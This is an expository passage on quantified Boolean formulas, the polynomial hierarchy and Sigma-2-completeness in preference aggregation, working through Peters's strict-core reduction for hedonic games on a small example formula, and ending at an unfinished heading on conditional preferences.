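# Quantified Boolean formulas and the complexity of preference aggregation above NP

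## Quantified formulas, the levels above NP and what a completeness proof shows

Preference aggregation means turning what the members of a group want into a single outcome, such as an elected president, a list of approved proposals or a division of people into teams. Social choice theorists study the rules for doing this, and since the late 1980s computer scientists have studied how much computation those rules require. Many of their results prove that a problem is NP-complete, which means roughly that a solution is easy to check but nobody knows a fast way to find one. Some problems are harder because even checking a proposed outcome can take too long. One example is deciding whether any outcome exists that no alternative defeats. Researchers measure the difficulty of such problems with quantified Boolean formulas (QBFs), true-or-false formulas in which "there exists" or "for all" binds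 every variable.

### From a voting question to two quantifiers

An outcome that no majority would replace exists if there is an outcome X such that, for every outcome Y, the voters who prefer Y to X do not outnumber those who prefer X to Y. Social choice theorists call such an X a weak Condorcet winner. A group may have none. Suppose one voter ranks a over b over c, a second ranks b over c over a, and a third ranks c over a over b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a, so every outcome loses to another.

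With three candidates, a person can settle the matter by hand, and with a few hundred, a computer can check every pair almost instantly. The task becomes much harder when outcomes are combinations. A town that votes yes or no on 20 proposals has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible packages and about 550 billion pairs of packages. With 100 proposals, there are more than 10³⁰ packages. Each package is still short to write down (100 yeses and noes), and if each voter's preferences are given in a compact form, such as a few rules, a computer can quickly count the votes between two packages.

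The question covers two problems. In the verification problem, the input includes an outcome X, and the task is to decide whether X is undefeated. The only quantifier left is "for every Y", so a single Y that beats X proves the answer is "no". In the existence problem, the task is to decide whether any undefeated X exists. Both answers then lack a short proof, because a proposed X proves "yes" only once every Y has been ruled out, and a Y that beats one X does not rule out the other candidates.

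### NP, coNP and the classes above them

Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no problems into classes. P contains the problems solvable in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the problems whose yes-answers have short proofs that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a Boolean formula's variables makes the formula true. The assignment is the proof. coNP contains the problems whose no-answers have such proofs, including the verification problem for weak Condorcet winners.

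The existence problem needs a further class. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, define Sigma-2 as the set of problems L for which there are a polynomial-time check M and a polynomial q such that, for every input w,

w ∈ L ⇔ ∃u ∀v M(w, u, v) = 1,

where u and v range over strings of length q(|w|), ∃ stands for "there exists" and ∀ for "for all". In the town's question w is the list of voters' preferences, u is the package X, v is the package Y, and M counts votes. Pi-2 has the quantifiers the other way round, ∀u ∃v. Its problems are the complements of those in Sigma-2: "does every outcome lose to some other outcome?" is one.

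Sigma-2 can also be described as "NP with an NP oracle", which is its usual name in the literature. An oracle is an imagined subroutine that answers any question of a given class in one step. An algorithm with an oracle for satisfiability can decide a Sigma-2 problem by guessing u and then using the oracle to find out whether some v makes the check fail. It accepts if none does. For the converse, Arora and Barak start from any guessing algorithm with such an oracle and put all its guesses, all the oracle's answers, and a satisfying assignment for every "yes" answer into one long "there exists". This leaves the "no" answers to confirm. Each means that no assignment satisfies the formula in question, so one "for all" covers them together.

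Theta-2 lies between NP and Sigma-2. It is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with one round of parallel questions to an NP oracle, so the algorithm must write down every question before it sees any answer. Lukasiewicz and Malizia, in *A novel characterization of the complexity class ΘPk*, define the same class by allowing a logarithmic number of questions asked one after another. To replace n parallel questions with sequential ones, an algorithm first finds how many of the answers are "yes" by binary search, which takes about log n questions. It then asks whether there is a set of exactly that many questions, each with a satisfying assignment, such that the original computation accepts when those questions are answered "yes" and the rest "no". Conversely, an algorithm that asks c·log n questions in sequence can receive only about n^c different sequences of answers, so a parallel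 algorithm can write out every question it might reach and submit them all at once.

Theta-2 matters for elections because it covers problems that involve counting and comparing. Lukasiewicz and Malizia prove that deciding whether one list of formulas contains more satisfiable ones than another is among the hardest problems in Theta-2, and they liken this to counting ballots. Delta-2 allows an algorithm to ask the NP oracle polynomially many questions, each of which may depend on the earlier answers. It contains Theta-2 and may be larger.

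The pattern continues upward. Sigma-k has k alternating blocks of quantifiers, the first of them "there exists", and Pi-k has k blocks of which the first is "for all". Sigma-1 is NP and Pi-1 is coNP. The union of all levels is the polynomial hierarchy. Above it stands PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. It contains the whole hierarchy, since an algorithm can try all values of u, v and the rest in turn and reuse the same memory. The inclusions that researchers have proved are

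P ⊆ NP ∩ coNP ⊆ NP ∪ coNP ⊆ Theta-2 ⊆ Delta-2 ⊆ Sigma-2 ∩ Pi-2,

and the same chain recurs one level up, from Sigma-2 and Pi-2 through Theta-3 and Delta-3 to the third level.

### Quantified Boolean formulas as a game

A quantified Boolean formula with k blocks has the form

(Q₁X₁)(Q₂X₂)…(QₖXₖ) φ(X₁, …, Xₖ),

where each Q is ∃ or ∀, the two alternate, each X is a set of Boolean variables, and the body φ is an ordinary formula without quantifiers. In a formula with two blocks, the variables of the first are the outer variables and those of the second the inner variables. As no variable is left free, the whole expression is simply true or false.

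One can read a quantified Boolean formula as a game between a proposer, who sets the variables under "there exists", and an opponent, who sets those under "for all". They move in the order of the quantifier blocks. The proposer wins if the body comes out true, and the formula is true exactly when the proposer can win whatever the opponent does. This closely fits voting, where the proposer puts forward an outcome and the opponent looks for another that defeats it. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2013), in *The Complexity of Online Manipulation of Sequential Elections*, describe strategic voting in the same terms, with a coalition of manipulators as one player and all the other voters as the second.

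The order of the moves matters. "For every y there is an x equal to y" is true, because whoever picks x has already seen y, but "There is an x equal to every y" is false.

A small formula will serve as the example throughout:

F(x, y) = (x or y) and (not-x or not-y) and (not-x or y).

The formula has one outer variable x, one inner variable y and three clauses. A clause is an "or" of variables or negated variables. The formula's truth table has four rows, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

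| x | y | x or y | not-x or not-y | not-x or y | F(x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The statement to evaluate is "there is an x such that no y makes F true", or ∃x ∀y not-F(x, y). If the proposer picks x = 0, the opponent can make F true by replying y = 1, and the proposer loses. If the proposer picks x = 1, F is false for either reply. The statement is therefore true, and x = 1 is the winning move. A proof that turns this formula into an election should make x = 1 an outcome that nothing defeats, and x = 0 an outcome that loses to whatever represents y = 1.

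### Complete problems, and the shape of the body

A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation of instances of A into instances of B that preserves the yes-or-no answer. B is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. A fast algorithm for a complete problem would therefore yield a fast algorithm for every problem in the class.

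Deciding whether a quantified formula is true is complete for each level of the hierarchy when the formula has the matching number of quantifier blocks. Schaefer and Umans (2002), in *Completeness in the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy*, a catalogue of complete problems above NP, credit this theorem to Larry Stockmeyer (*The polynomial-time hierarchy*, 1976) and Celia Wrathall (*Complete sets and the polynomial-time hierarchy*, 1976). Albert Meyer and Stockmeyer had introduced the hierarchy a few years earlier and shown that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the number of blocks is unlimited.

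| Class | Form of the question | A complete problem |
|---|---|---|
| NP | ∃u, then a quick check | Does some assignment satisfy a given CNF formula? |
| coNP | ∀u, then a quick check | Does every assignment satisfy a given DNF formula? |
| Theta-2 | quick computation with one round of parallel NP questions | Does one list of formulas contain more satisfiable ones than another? |
| Sigma-2 | ∃u ∀v, then a quick check | Is ∃X ∀Y D(X, Y) true, for a DNF formula D? |
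| Pi-2 | ∀u ∃v, then a quick check | Is ∀X ∃Y C(X, Y) true, for a CNF formula C? |
| Sigma-k | k alternating blocks, ∃ first | Is a QBF with k blocks, ∃ first, true? |
| PSPACE | no fixed limit on the number of blocks | Is a QBF true? |

The abbreviations in the last column give the form of the body. A formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) is an "and" of clauses, as F is. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an "or" of terms, where each term is an "and" of variables or negated variables. The theorem still holds if every clause or term has exactly three entries, but the body must be in CNF if the last block is "there exists" and in DNF if it is "for all".

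The reason is how one turns a check M into a formula. For inputs of a fixed length, M becomes a circuit of simple gates. For each gate, one adds a variable and a few short clauses that force the variable to take its correct value. These new variables join the last block. If that block is "there exists", the body becomes "all the clauses hold and the output gate is 1", which is a CNF. If it is "for all", the body becomes "some clause fails or the output gate is 1". This is a DNF, because a clause fails when all its entries are false, which can be written as a term.

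If C is in CNF, which is the wrong shape here, deciding whether ∃X ∀Y C(X, Y) is true drops a level, to NP. An "and" of clauses holds for every Y exactly when each clause does, and a clause holds for every Y exactly when X makes one of its entries true or the clause contains an inner variable together with its negation. So one can discard clauses of the latter kind, delete the inner variables from the rest, and look for an X that satisfies what is left, which is an ordinary satisfiability problem. In the running example, ∃x ∀y F(x, y) becomes "x and not-x and not-x", which no x satisfies. This matches the truth table, where neither value of x gives F the value 1 in both of its rows.

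Negation turns the one shape into the other. For the running formula,

not-F(x, y) = (not-x and not-y) or (x and y) or (x and not-y),

a DNF with three terms. After x = 1 it reduces to "y or not-y", which every y satisfies. To decide whether every assignment satisfies a DNF is complete for coNP, so here the inner check keeps its full difficulty. Many proofs in social choice keep the CNF and negate it, "there is an X such that no Y satisfies all the clauses", because clauses are easier to imitate with voters. The two versions are the same problem. F itself is a toy, of course. Its clauses have two entries each, and quantified formulas with a CNF body of that kind have a fast algorithm; hardness begins with three.

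A completeness proof can also start from a variant in Schaefer and Umans's list of more than 80 complete problems. One, which they credit to Dániel Marx, is to decide whether some X has exactly one Y that satisfies a CNF formula with three entries per clause. This problem is complete for Sigma-2, and for F the answer is yes, because when x = 0 only y = 1 satisfies the formula. Another, from Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob, is to decide whether every X has a Y for which each clause contains both a true and a false entry. It is complete for Pi-2, as is deciding whether every X has a Y that satisfies at least k clauses. For F, the answer to this last problem is yes for k = 2 and no for k = 3, because when x = 1, either value of y makes one clause false.

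### Counting quantifiers, and why the count is only an upper bound

To place a question about group decisions in the hierarchy, one writes it as quantifiers over objects of polynomial length followed by a polynomial-time test, merges neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind, and counts the blocks. If there are two blocks and the first is "there exists", the question is in Sigma-2. A full ranking of 2¹⁰⁰ packages is too long, so a quantifier over such rankings does not count. If the final test contains an NP question, as it does under voting rules whose winners are hard to compute, the count must include that question's quantifier.

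The quantifier count shows only that the problem is no harder than the level in question, and it may be much easier. When the candidates are listed explicitly, the weak Condorcet question has the form ∃∀ but belongs to P. The CNF case above has two blocks but belongs to NP. Arora and Barak give the example of deciding whether the largest independent set in a graph (a set of vertices no two of which share an edge) has size exactly k. This holds if there exists a set S such that, for every set S′, S is an independent set of k vertices and S′ is not an independent set of k + 1 or more vertices. That is a Sigma-2 form, but the condition on S′ does not depend on S, so the quantifiers can be swapped and the problem is also in Pi-2. Two questions to an NP oracle settle it (is there an independent set of size k, and is there one of size k + 1?), so it is in Theta-2. In the town's question, by contrast,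 Y has to beat the particular X under consideration. One should look for this kind of dependence before expecting a problem to be complete for the second level, though it does not prove completeness by itself.

### The two halves of a completeness proof

A completeness proof consists of membership and hardness. Membership is the upper bound, and in most of the cases to come it takes a line or two of quantifier counting. Hardness takes more work, since it means that every problem in the class reduces to the voting problem. Because reductions compose, it is enough to reduce from one problem already known to be complete, which here is deciding whether a formula ∃X ∀Y not-F(X, Y) is true. The proof gives an algorithm that turns any such formula into voters, candidates or coalitions such that the group has a winner exactly when the formula is true. One must therefore prove both that a true formula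 yields a winner and that a false one leaves the group with no winner, even among outcomes that match no assignment to the variables.

A hardness proof must translate formulas into elections. The reverse translation, from elections into formulas, is easy to mistake for a hardness proof, but it gives only an upper bound and a way to hand the problem to a solver.

Membership can be much easier to prove than hardness. An example from outside voting is the problem of deciding whether a Boolean formula has an equivalent formula smaller than a given size. Membership in Sigma-2 is immediate, because the condition is that some smaller formula agrees with the original on every assignment. Michael Garey and David Johnson listed the problem as open in their 1979 handbook of NP-completeness. According to Schaefer and Umans, Edith Hemaspaandra and Gerd Wechsung later proved it hard for Theta-2, and David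 Buchfuhrer and Christopher Umans then proved it complete for Sigma-2. The completeness proof used a looser kind of reduction, which may query the target problem several times.

The existence problem is not necessarily hard when verification is. Checking whether a given outcome is stable may be coNP-complete even when every group has a stable outcome, in which case the answer to the existence problem is always "yes".

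### The assumption behind the word "harder"

Completeness results are theorems, but the claim that a Sigma-2-complete problem is harder than an NP-complete one rests on the conjecture that the hierarchy does not collapse, meaning that its levels do not all become equal from some point on. Arora and Barak prove that if P = NP, the whole hierarchy shrinks to P. A second-level question has the form ∃u ∀v. For a given u, the remaining question is in coNP, so if P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm decides it. That algorithm can replace the quantifier over v, which leaves an NP question with a single "there exists", and this is also in P by assumption. Repeating the step proves the result for higher levels. A proof that any two levels differ would therefore also prove P ≠ NP.

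Nobody has publicly resolved whether P equals NP. Lance Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a post on the blog Computational Complexity dated 3 December 2026, that P versus NP is now the biggest open problem in mathematics and that there are no good approaches to it. He believes P ≠ NP and expects no proof in his lifetime, by human or machine. Most computer scientists also believe P ≠ NP, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026).

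On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant posed in the 1970s. The theorem states that no polynomial-size circuits built from additions and multiplications compute the permanent, a polynomial in the entries of a matrix that looks like the determinant without the minus signs. The permanent is relevant to the hierarchy because Seinosuke Toda had shown that every problem at every level reduces to computing it. But as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones, so the theorem separates none of the classes defined above.

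The other result, the two companies' refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, points the opposite way. The hypothesis says that satisfiability with three entries per clause requires time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. An algorithm that beats every such bound can still be far slower than polynomial, and the completeness proofs never relied on the hypothesis. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent because of the refutation, then raised it to 96 because of VP ≠ VNP. The next day, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof "is not far". Fortnow disagrees with him about how near a proof is, but both expect it to show that P ≠ NP.

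A proof that P ≠ NP would show that no fast algorithm solves a Sigma-2-complete voting problem. Placing the problem outside NP requires the stronger statement NP ≠ coNP. Sigma-2 ≠ Pi-2, which is stronger still, would be enough to place it outside Theta-2 and Delta-2. Neither statement is known to follow from P ≠ NP.

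## Stable partitions into groups: a complete reduction worked by hand

Dividing people into teams, households or research groups is a good problem for working through a second-level completeness proof in full. Economists model it as a hedonic game, in which each agent ranks the groups it could belong to and does not care how the agents outside its group are grouped. An outcome is a partition, which puts every agent in exactly one group.

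### The core and the strict core

A group S blocks a partition if every member of S strictly prefers S to their group in the partition. Such a group is called a blocking coalition. A partition is core-stable if no group blocks it, and the core is the set of all core-stable partitions.

The core can be empty. *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation* (Woeginger 2012) gives an example with three agents, each of whom prefers being in a pair to being alone, and being alone to being in a group of three. Agent a prefers pairing with b to pairing with c, b prefers c to a, and c prefers a to b. If a and b are paired, b and c both gain by pairing instead. If b and c are paired, a and c both gain by pairing, and if a and c are paired, a and b do. If everyone is alone, any two gain by pairing, and in a group of three each agent gains by leaving. So each of the five partitions has a blocking group,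 much as every candidate in a majority cycle loses to another.

A group weakly blocks a partition if moving to the group would leave none of its members worse off and at least one better off. A partition that no group weakly blocks is strict-core-stable, and therefore also core-stable. Peters (2015), in *Precise Complexity of the Core in Dichotomous and Additive Hedonic Games*, defends this notion of blocking by arguing that indifferent agents are easy to persuade to move, especially if the one who gains can share some of the profit.

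Both existence problems have the form "is there a partition such that, for every group S, S does not (weakly) block it?" They belong to Sigma-2 whenever an algorithm can tell in polynomial time which of two groups an agent prefers. Whether they are hard for Sigma-2 depends on how the input describes the preferences. If each agent lists every group that it likes at least as much as being alone, every group that could block a partition appears in the input. An algorithm can then check a given partition in polynomial time, and the existence problem for the core is NP-complete, a result that Woeginger credits to Coralio Ballester. These lists can be exponentially long, so researchers look for shorter descriptions.

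### Agents with propositional goals

In a Boolean hedonic game, introduced in *Boolean Hedonic Games* (Aziz, Harrenstein and colleagues, 2015), each agent approves some groups and disapproves of the rest, and makes no finer distinctions. The input gives each agent a goal, a propositional formula about who is in the agent's group. An agent with the goal "(j or k) and not l" approves any group that it shares with j or k but not with l.

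Every Boolean hedonic game has a core-stable partition. To build one, Aziz and colleagues look for a group that all its members approve, make it as large as possible, set it aside and repeat with the remaining agents. When no such group is left, the remaining agents stay alone. An agent in an approved group has nothing to gain by leaving, so a blocking coalition could contain only agents who were left alone. All of them would have to approve it, but no group of these agents has the approval of all its members.

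A core-stable partition therefore always exists, but finding one is still hard. Peters (2016) proves this with a short reduction in *Complexity of Hedonic Games with Dichotomous Preferences*. The reduction creates one agent for each variable of a propositional formula and gives every agent that formula as its goal. The members of a group then all approve it or all disapprove. If a core-stable partition contains an approved group, setting that group's variables to true and the others to false satisfies the formula. If it contains none, no assignment with at least one true variable satisfies the formula, because the agents for the true variables would form a blocking coalition. The all-false assignment can be tested separately. An algorithm that finds core-stable partitions would therefore solve satisfiability.

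The same game shows that verification is coNP-complete, because only a group that encodes a satisfying assignment can block the partition in which everyone is alone. But the procedure above finds a core-stable partition in polynomial time if it can use an NP oracle to search for approved groups, so finding one is not a second-level problem.

The strict core of a Boolean game can be empty. Suppose agent 1 wants to be with 2 but not 3, agent 3 wants to be with 2 but not 1, and agent 2 is happy with either of them. If 1 and 2 form a pair, 3 gains by pairing with 2, who loses nothing. If 2 and 3 form a pair, 1 can do the same. In the other three partitions both 1 and 3 are dissatisfied, and 1 and 2 weakly block. Aziz and colleagues omit the condition that 1 and 3 avoid each other, but the example needs it, since otherwise all three would be satisfied in one group.

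### Peters's reduction for the strict core

Peters proves that deciding whether a Boolean hedonic game has a strict-core-stable partition is Sigma-2-complete. To prove hardness, he starts from a formula ∃X ∀Y not-F(X, Y), where F is an "and" of clauses, each with two or three literals (variables or their negations). In the game he builds, a stable partition encodes values for X, and a weakly blocking group encodes values for Y that make F true.

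The game has four agents for each outer variable, two for each inner variable, one for each clause, and one agent, q, for the whole formula. Most agents are named after a literal or a clause.

| Agent | Approves a group when |
|---|---|
| xᵢ | it contains not-xᵢ and fᵢ, and tᵢ is absent |
| not-xᵢ | it contains xᵢ and tᵢ, and fᵢ is absent |
| tᵢ, fᵢ | q is absent |
| yⱼ | not-yⱼ is absent |
| not-yⱼ | yⱼ is absent |
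| clause agent cₖ | q is absent, or the group contains cₖ₊₁ and at least one literal of clause k |
| last clause agent | q is absent, or the group contains at least one literal of the last clause |
| formula agent q | it contains c₁ and at least one of x₁ and not-x₁ |

**A true formula gives a stable partition.** If the formula is true, we can fix values for X under which no Y satisfies F. We form the group {tᵢ, xᵢ, not-xᵢ} for every true xᵢ and {fᵢ, xᵢ, not-xᵢ} for every false xᵢ, and put each remaining agent in a group by itself. In each group of three, the agent named after the false literal has its goal and the one named after the true literal does not. The only other dissatisfied agent is q, because c₁ is not in its group. Suppose some group S weakly blocks this partition.

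1. Someone in S gains, and it must be a true outer literal or q. A true literal can reach its goal only in a group with its negation, which would then lose its own goal. So q is the one that gains.
2. S therefore contains c₁. While alone, c₁ had its goal, so it must still have it in S. Since q is present, S must contain a literal of clause 1 and also c₂. The same argument applies to c₂ and so on down the chain, so S contains every clause agent and at least one literal of every clause.
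3. S contains no false outer literal. Such an agent already has its goal and would keep it only if tᵢ or fᵢ came along, but both of those would lose by joining a group with q.
4. S never contains both yⱼ and not-yⱼ, since each had its goal while alone.

The literals in S thus describe an assignment that agrees with the chosen X and satisfies every clause. An inner variable missing from S may take either value. No such assignment exists, so S does not exist.

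**A stable partition gives a true formula.** In any strict-core-stable partition, the agents xᵢ and not-xᵢ cannot both have their goals, because they would have to share a group that both contains and lacks tᵢ. If neither had its goal, {tᵢ, xᵢ, not-xᵢ} would weakly block, because not-xᵢ would gain, xᵢ would be no worse off, and tᵢ has its goal in any group without q. So exactly one of the two has its goal. For every i, we set the literal that lacks its goal to true.

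The formula agent q cannot have its goal in this partition. It would need x₁ or not-x₁ in its group. One of those two has its goal, so each of them shares a group with t₁ or f₁, and that agent would rather be alone than with q.

Suppose now that some Y, together with these values of X, satisfies F. Then q, all the clause agents and all the true literals, outer and inner, can form a group. q gains in this group. Every clause agent has its goal because its clause contains a true literal, and every true inner literal has its goal because its negation is absent. The true outer literals lack their goals, but they lacked them before. The group therefore weakly blocks the partition, which contradicts its stability. Hence no Y satisfies F, and the formula is true.

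### The ten agents for the running example

For F(x, y) = (x or y) and (not-x or not-y) and (not-x or y), the construction gives ten agents: four for x, two for y, three for the clauses, and q. The proof prescribes these partitions for the two values of x:

- x = 1: {t, x, not-x}, with f, y, not-y, c₁, c₂, c₃ and q alone
- x = 0: {f, x, not-x}, with t, y, not-y, c₁, c₂, c₃ and q alone

The table shows which agents achieve their goals in each partition, and which would achieve them in the group B = {q, c₁, c₂, c₃, not-x, y}.

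| Agent | Approves a group when | x = 1 | x = 0 | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | not-x and f are in, t is out | no | yes | |
| not-x | x and t are in, f is out | yes | no | no |
| t | q is out | yes | yes | |
| f | q is out | yes | yes | |
| y | not-y is out | yes | yes | yes |
| not-y | y is out | yes | yes | |
| c₁ | q is out, or c₂ is in with x or y | yes | yes | yes |
| c₂ | q is out, or c₃ is in with not-x or not-y | yes | yes | yes |
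| c₃ | q is out, or not-x or y is in | yes | yes | yes |
| q | c₁ is in with x or not-x | no | no | yes |

For x = 0, B weakly blocks the partition because the formula agent gains, the three clause agents and y keep their goals, and not-x has no goal to lose. B contains y because y = 1 is the reply that makes F true when x = 0.

For x = 1, B fails because not-x now has its goal and would lose it. Any other weakly blocking group would also need q and all three clause agents. It could not include not-x, because not-x would then require t, and t will not join a group with q. Without not-x, c₂ needs not-y and c₃ needs y, but y and not-y will not share a group. So no group weakly blocks the partition. This conflict mirrors the formula, where setting x = 1 reduces the last two clauses to "not-y" and "y".

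Both partitions are core-stable in the ordinary sense, because every member of a blocking coalition has to gain and the only dissatisfied agents, q and one outer literal, cannot satisfy each other. The difference between x = 1 and x = 0 appears only in the strict core.

Ten agents can form 115,975 different partitions, and most do not resemble either of the two above. The second half of the proof deals with these. For instance, if every agent is alone, {t, x, not-x} weakly blocks the partition, and if all ten are together, t gains by leaving.

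Several goals are meant to stop agents from cheating. Dropping any of the conditions below would let a group weakly block the partition for x = 1, and the game would give the wrong answer.

| Condition dropped | Group that would then weakly block | How it would cheat |
|---|---|---|
| t refuses q | {q, c₁, c₂, c₃, x, not-x, t} | x counts as both true and false |
| y and not-y refuse each other | {q, c₁, c₂, c₃, x, y, not-y} | y counts as both true and false |
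| each clause agent requires the next | {q, c₁, x} | clauses 2 and 3 go unchecked |

The requirement that q be with x₁ or not-x₁ prevents the opposite error, a stable partition for a false formula. Suppose F were the single clause (y₁ or y₂), which the inner variables can satisfy on their own. Without the requirement, q could be in the group {q, c₁, y₁} from the start and have nothing left to gain, so the partition would be stable although the formula is false. The requirement rules this out because q then needs a literal that is already in a group with t₁ or f₁.

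### Formulas in which each variable occurs only a few times

Peters's paper starts from a restricted version of the formula problem, in which each outer variable occurs exactly once plain and once negated, and each inner variable occurs exactly three times, at least once in each form. F violates these limits because the outer variable x occurs three times. The Boolean proof above still holds, since it never uses the limits. They matter for additive preferences, where every occurrence of a variable adds to the number of agents that someone must care about.

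To enforce the limits, Peters replaces each occurrence of a variable with a new inner variable and adds a circle of implications that forces all the copies to be equal. For F, this gives the clauses (x₁ or y), (not-x₂ or not-y) and (not-x₃ or y), together with

(not-x or x₁), (not-x₁ or x₂), (not-x₂ or x₃), (not-x₃ or x).

If x is true, the circle makes x₁, x₂ and x₃ true in turn. If x is false, the last clause makes x₃ false, and then x₂ and x₁ must be false too. The new formula has one outer variable, four inner variables and seven clauses, so the construction would produce 20 agents instead of ten.

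There is little room to tighten the limits further, as *On the Hardness of Satisfiability with Bounded Occurrences in the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy* (2018) explains. If every outer variable occurs only once, the proposer makes that entry false, and deciding whether no Y satisfies the remaining clauses is in coNP. If every inner variable occurs at most twice, the problem drops to NP. A variable that occurs once plain and once negated can satisfy only one of its two clauses, so finding a satisfying Y for a given X amounts to matching clauses with different variables, for which fast algorithms exist. Within these bounds, Döcker, Dorn and colleagues (2019), in *Placing quantified variants of 3-SAT...*, prove that the problem remains hard even when every clause has three different variables, every outer variable occurs once plain and once negated, every inner variable occurs twice plain and twice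 negated, and there are equally many outer and inner variables.

### From goals to numbers

The difficulty remains when preferences are simpler than goals written as formulas. In an additive hedonic game, each agent assigns a number to every other agent and judges a group by the sum of its members' numbers. Sung and Dimitrov (2005) proved in *On core membership testing for hedonic coalition formation games* that verification is already coNP-complete for these games. Woeginger (2013) showed in *A hardness result for core stability in additive hedonic games* that deciding whether a core-stable partition exists is Sigma-2-complete. His reduction did not cover the strict core, and his survey posed that case as an open problem.

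Peters solved it by rebuilding the Boolean construction with numbers. A single reduction works for both the core and the strict core, even when valuations are symmetric (any two agents assign each other the same number) and each agent gives a non-zero value to at most ten others.

In place of q, the clause agents form a circle, and each has its own helper. A clause agent values its helper at 30, each of its two neighbours in the circle at 13, and each literal in its clause at 5. The helper brings large negative values to any group that includes those neighbours or literals, so a clause agent must choose between its helper and the others. Both neighbours and one literal are worth 13 + 13 + 5 = 31, which is more than the helper. Both neighbours without a literal are worth only 26, and one neighbour with three literals only 28. A clause agent therefore leaves its helper only if both neighbours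 leave theirs and a literal in its clause joins the group. Because this holds for every agent in the circle, either all the clause agents leave their helpers or none does.

The outer variables need a similar balance. When x is true, the group {t, x, not-x} gives x 14 − 10 = 4 and not-x 20 − 10 = 10. Joining the clause agents is worth 5 to either literal, so the true one will move but the false one will not. An inner literal gets 0 alone and at least 5 with the clause agents, but it will not join a group that contains its negation. If some Y satisfies F, everyone in the departing group strictly gains, so the proof also covers the ordinary core. Clause agents have the most non-zero values: two for their neighbours, two for the neighbours' helpers, one for their own helper, three for literals and up to two for t and f agents that must stay away.

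Additive preferences do not always raise the existence problem to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Suppose each agent sees every other agent as a friend or an enemy, and avoiding enemies matters more than having any number of friends. A core-stable partition then always exists, because one can build it by repeatedly setting aside the largest group of mutual friends. Verifying that a given partition is core-stable is still coNP-complete, and Woeginger uses this case as an example of hard verification with easy existence. If agents may also be neutral towards one another, the existence problems for the core and the strict core are both Sigma-2-complete. Without neutrality, the complexity of strict-core existence is unsettled. *Friend- and Enemy-oriented Hedonic Games With Strangers* (2024) lists only a proof that it is hard for DP, the class of problems that combine one NP question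 and one coNP question with "and".

Altruistic hedonic games, in which agents also consider their friends' satisfaction, are another unfinished case. *Solving Four Open Problems about Core Stability in Altruistic Hedonic Games* (2025) completes the proof that verifying core stability is coNP-complete in all the standard variants, but nobody has yet classified the existence problem. More generally, *Simple Causes of Complexity in Hedonic Games* (Peters and Elkind, 2015) gives mild conditions that make core existence NP-hard for many kinds of preferences. Roughly, it is enough that agents can rank pairs as they like and dislike groups with too many enemies. NP-hardness is only a lower bound, and proving Sigma-2-hardness takes a construction that also encodes the second quantifier.

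### The size of the blocking group

Peters attributes the second-level hardness to blocking groups that can be very large. In his constructions, they contain every clause agent. If only groups of at most k members may leave, for a fixed k, an algorithm can check all of them in polynomial time, so the existence problem is in NP. Hanaka, Köhler and Lampis (2024), in *Core Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games of Low Treewidth*, prove that this restricted problem is still NP-complete for every k ≥ 3.

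The problem can remain hard even when the network of who cares about whom is simple. Hanaka and colleagues show that the unrestricted problem stays Sigma-2-complete even if every non-zero value involves at least one of twelve particular agents. They give an algorithm that is efficient when each agent cares about few others and the network is close to a tree, but its running time grows double-exponentially as the network becomes less tree-like. Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, they prove that no algorithm can do substantially better.

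### Averages instead of sums

In a fractional hedonic game, an agent values a group by adding up its values for the members and dividing by the group's size, counting itself. The simplest such games have symmetric values of 0 and 1, so a graph of friendships describes the whole game. If agents used sums instead of averages, putting everyone together would always be core-stable, since nobody gains by having fewer friends in the group. Averaging can make that group unstable because non-friends lower an agent's value. Suppose six people form two triangles of friends, and each person also has one friend in the other triangle. All together, each has three friends in a group of six, a value of 1/2. A triangle alone gives each member 2/3, so either triangle blocks the group of six.

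*Fractional Hedonic Games* (Aziz, Brandl and colleagues, 2017) gives a friendship graph with 40 agents whose core is empty, and uses it to prove that deciding whether the core is non-empty is Sigma-2-complete even with these 0-1 symmetric values. The reduction starts from a two-quantifier problem about cliques (groups of mutual friends) instead of a quantified formula. To force a certain agent to join a group elsewhere, it adds 39 others that, together with that agent, form a copy of the 40-agent game. If the agent joins a good enough group outside the copy, the 39 can be partitioned stably. Otherwise, no partition of the whole game is stable.

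Empty cores may be rare in practice. Aziz and colleagues report that Eric Weese and colleagues sampled 10 million random symmetric fractional games with weighted friendships, and every one had a core-stable partition.

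## Majority winners when the candidates are combinations of issues

Like partitions, packages of decisions on separate issues, as in the town's vote on its proposals, are too numerous to list. Here nobody can break away, and a package fails if there is another package that more than half the voters prefer to it.

On the day of the 2012 US presidential election, Californians also voted on eleven referendums, which could come out in 2¹¹ = 2,048 ways. With n yes-or-no issues there are 2ⁿ possible outcomes, and no notation can describe every ranking of them briefly. There are (2ⁿ)! rankings, so for n = 20 it takes about 19 million bits to identify one. A compact language has to exploit regularities in people's preferences, and it will be unable to express many possible rankings.

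### Conditional preferences and improving flips

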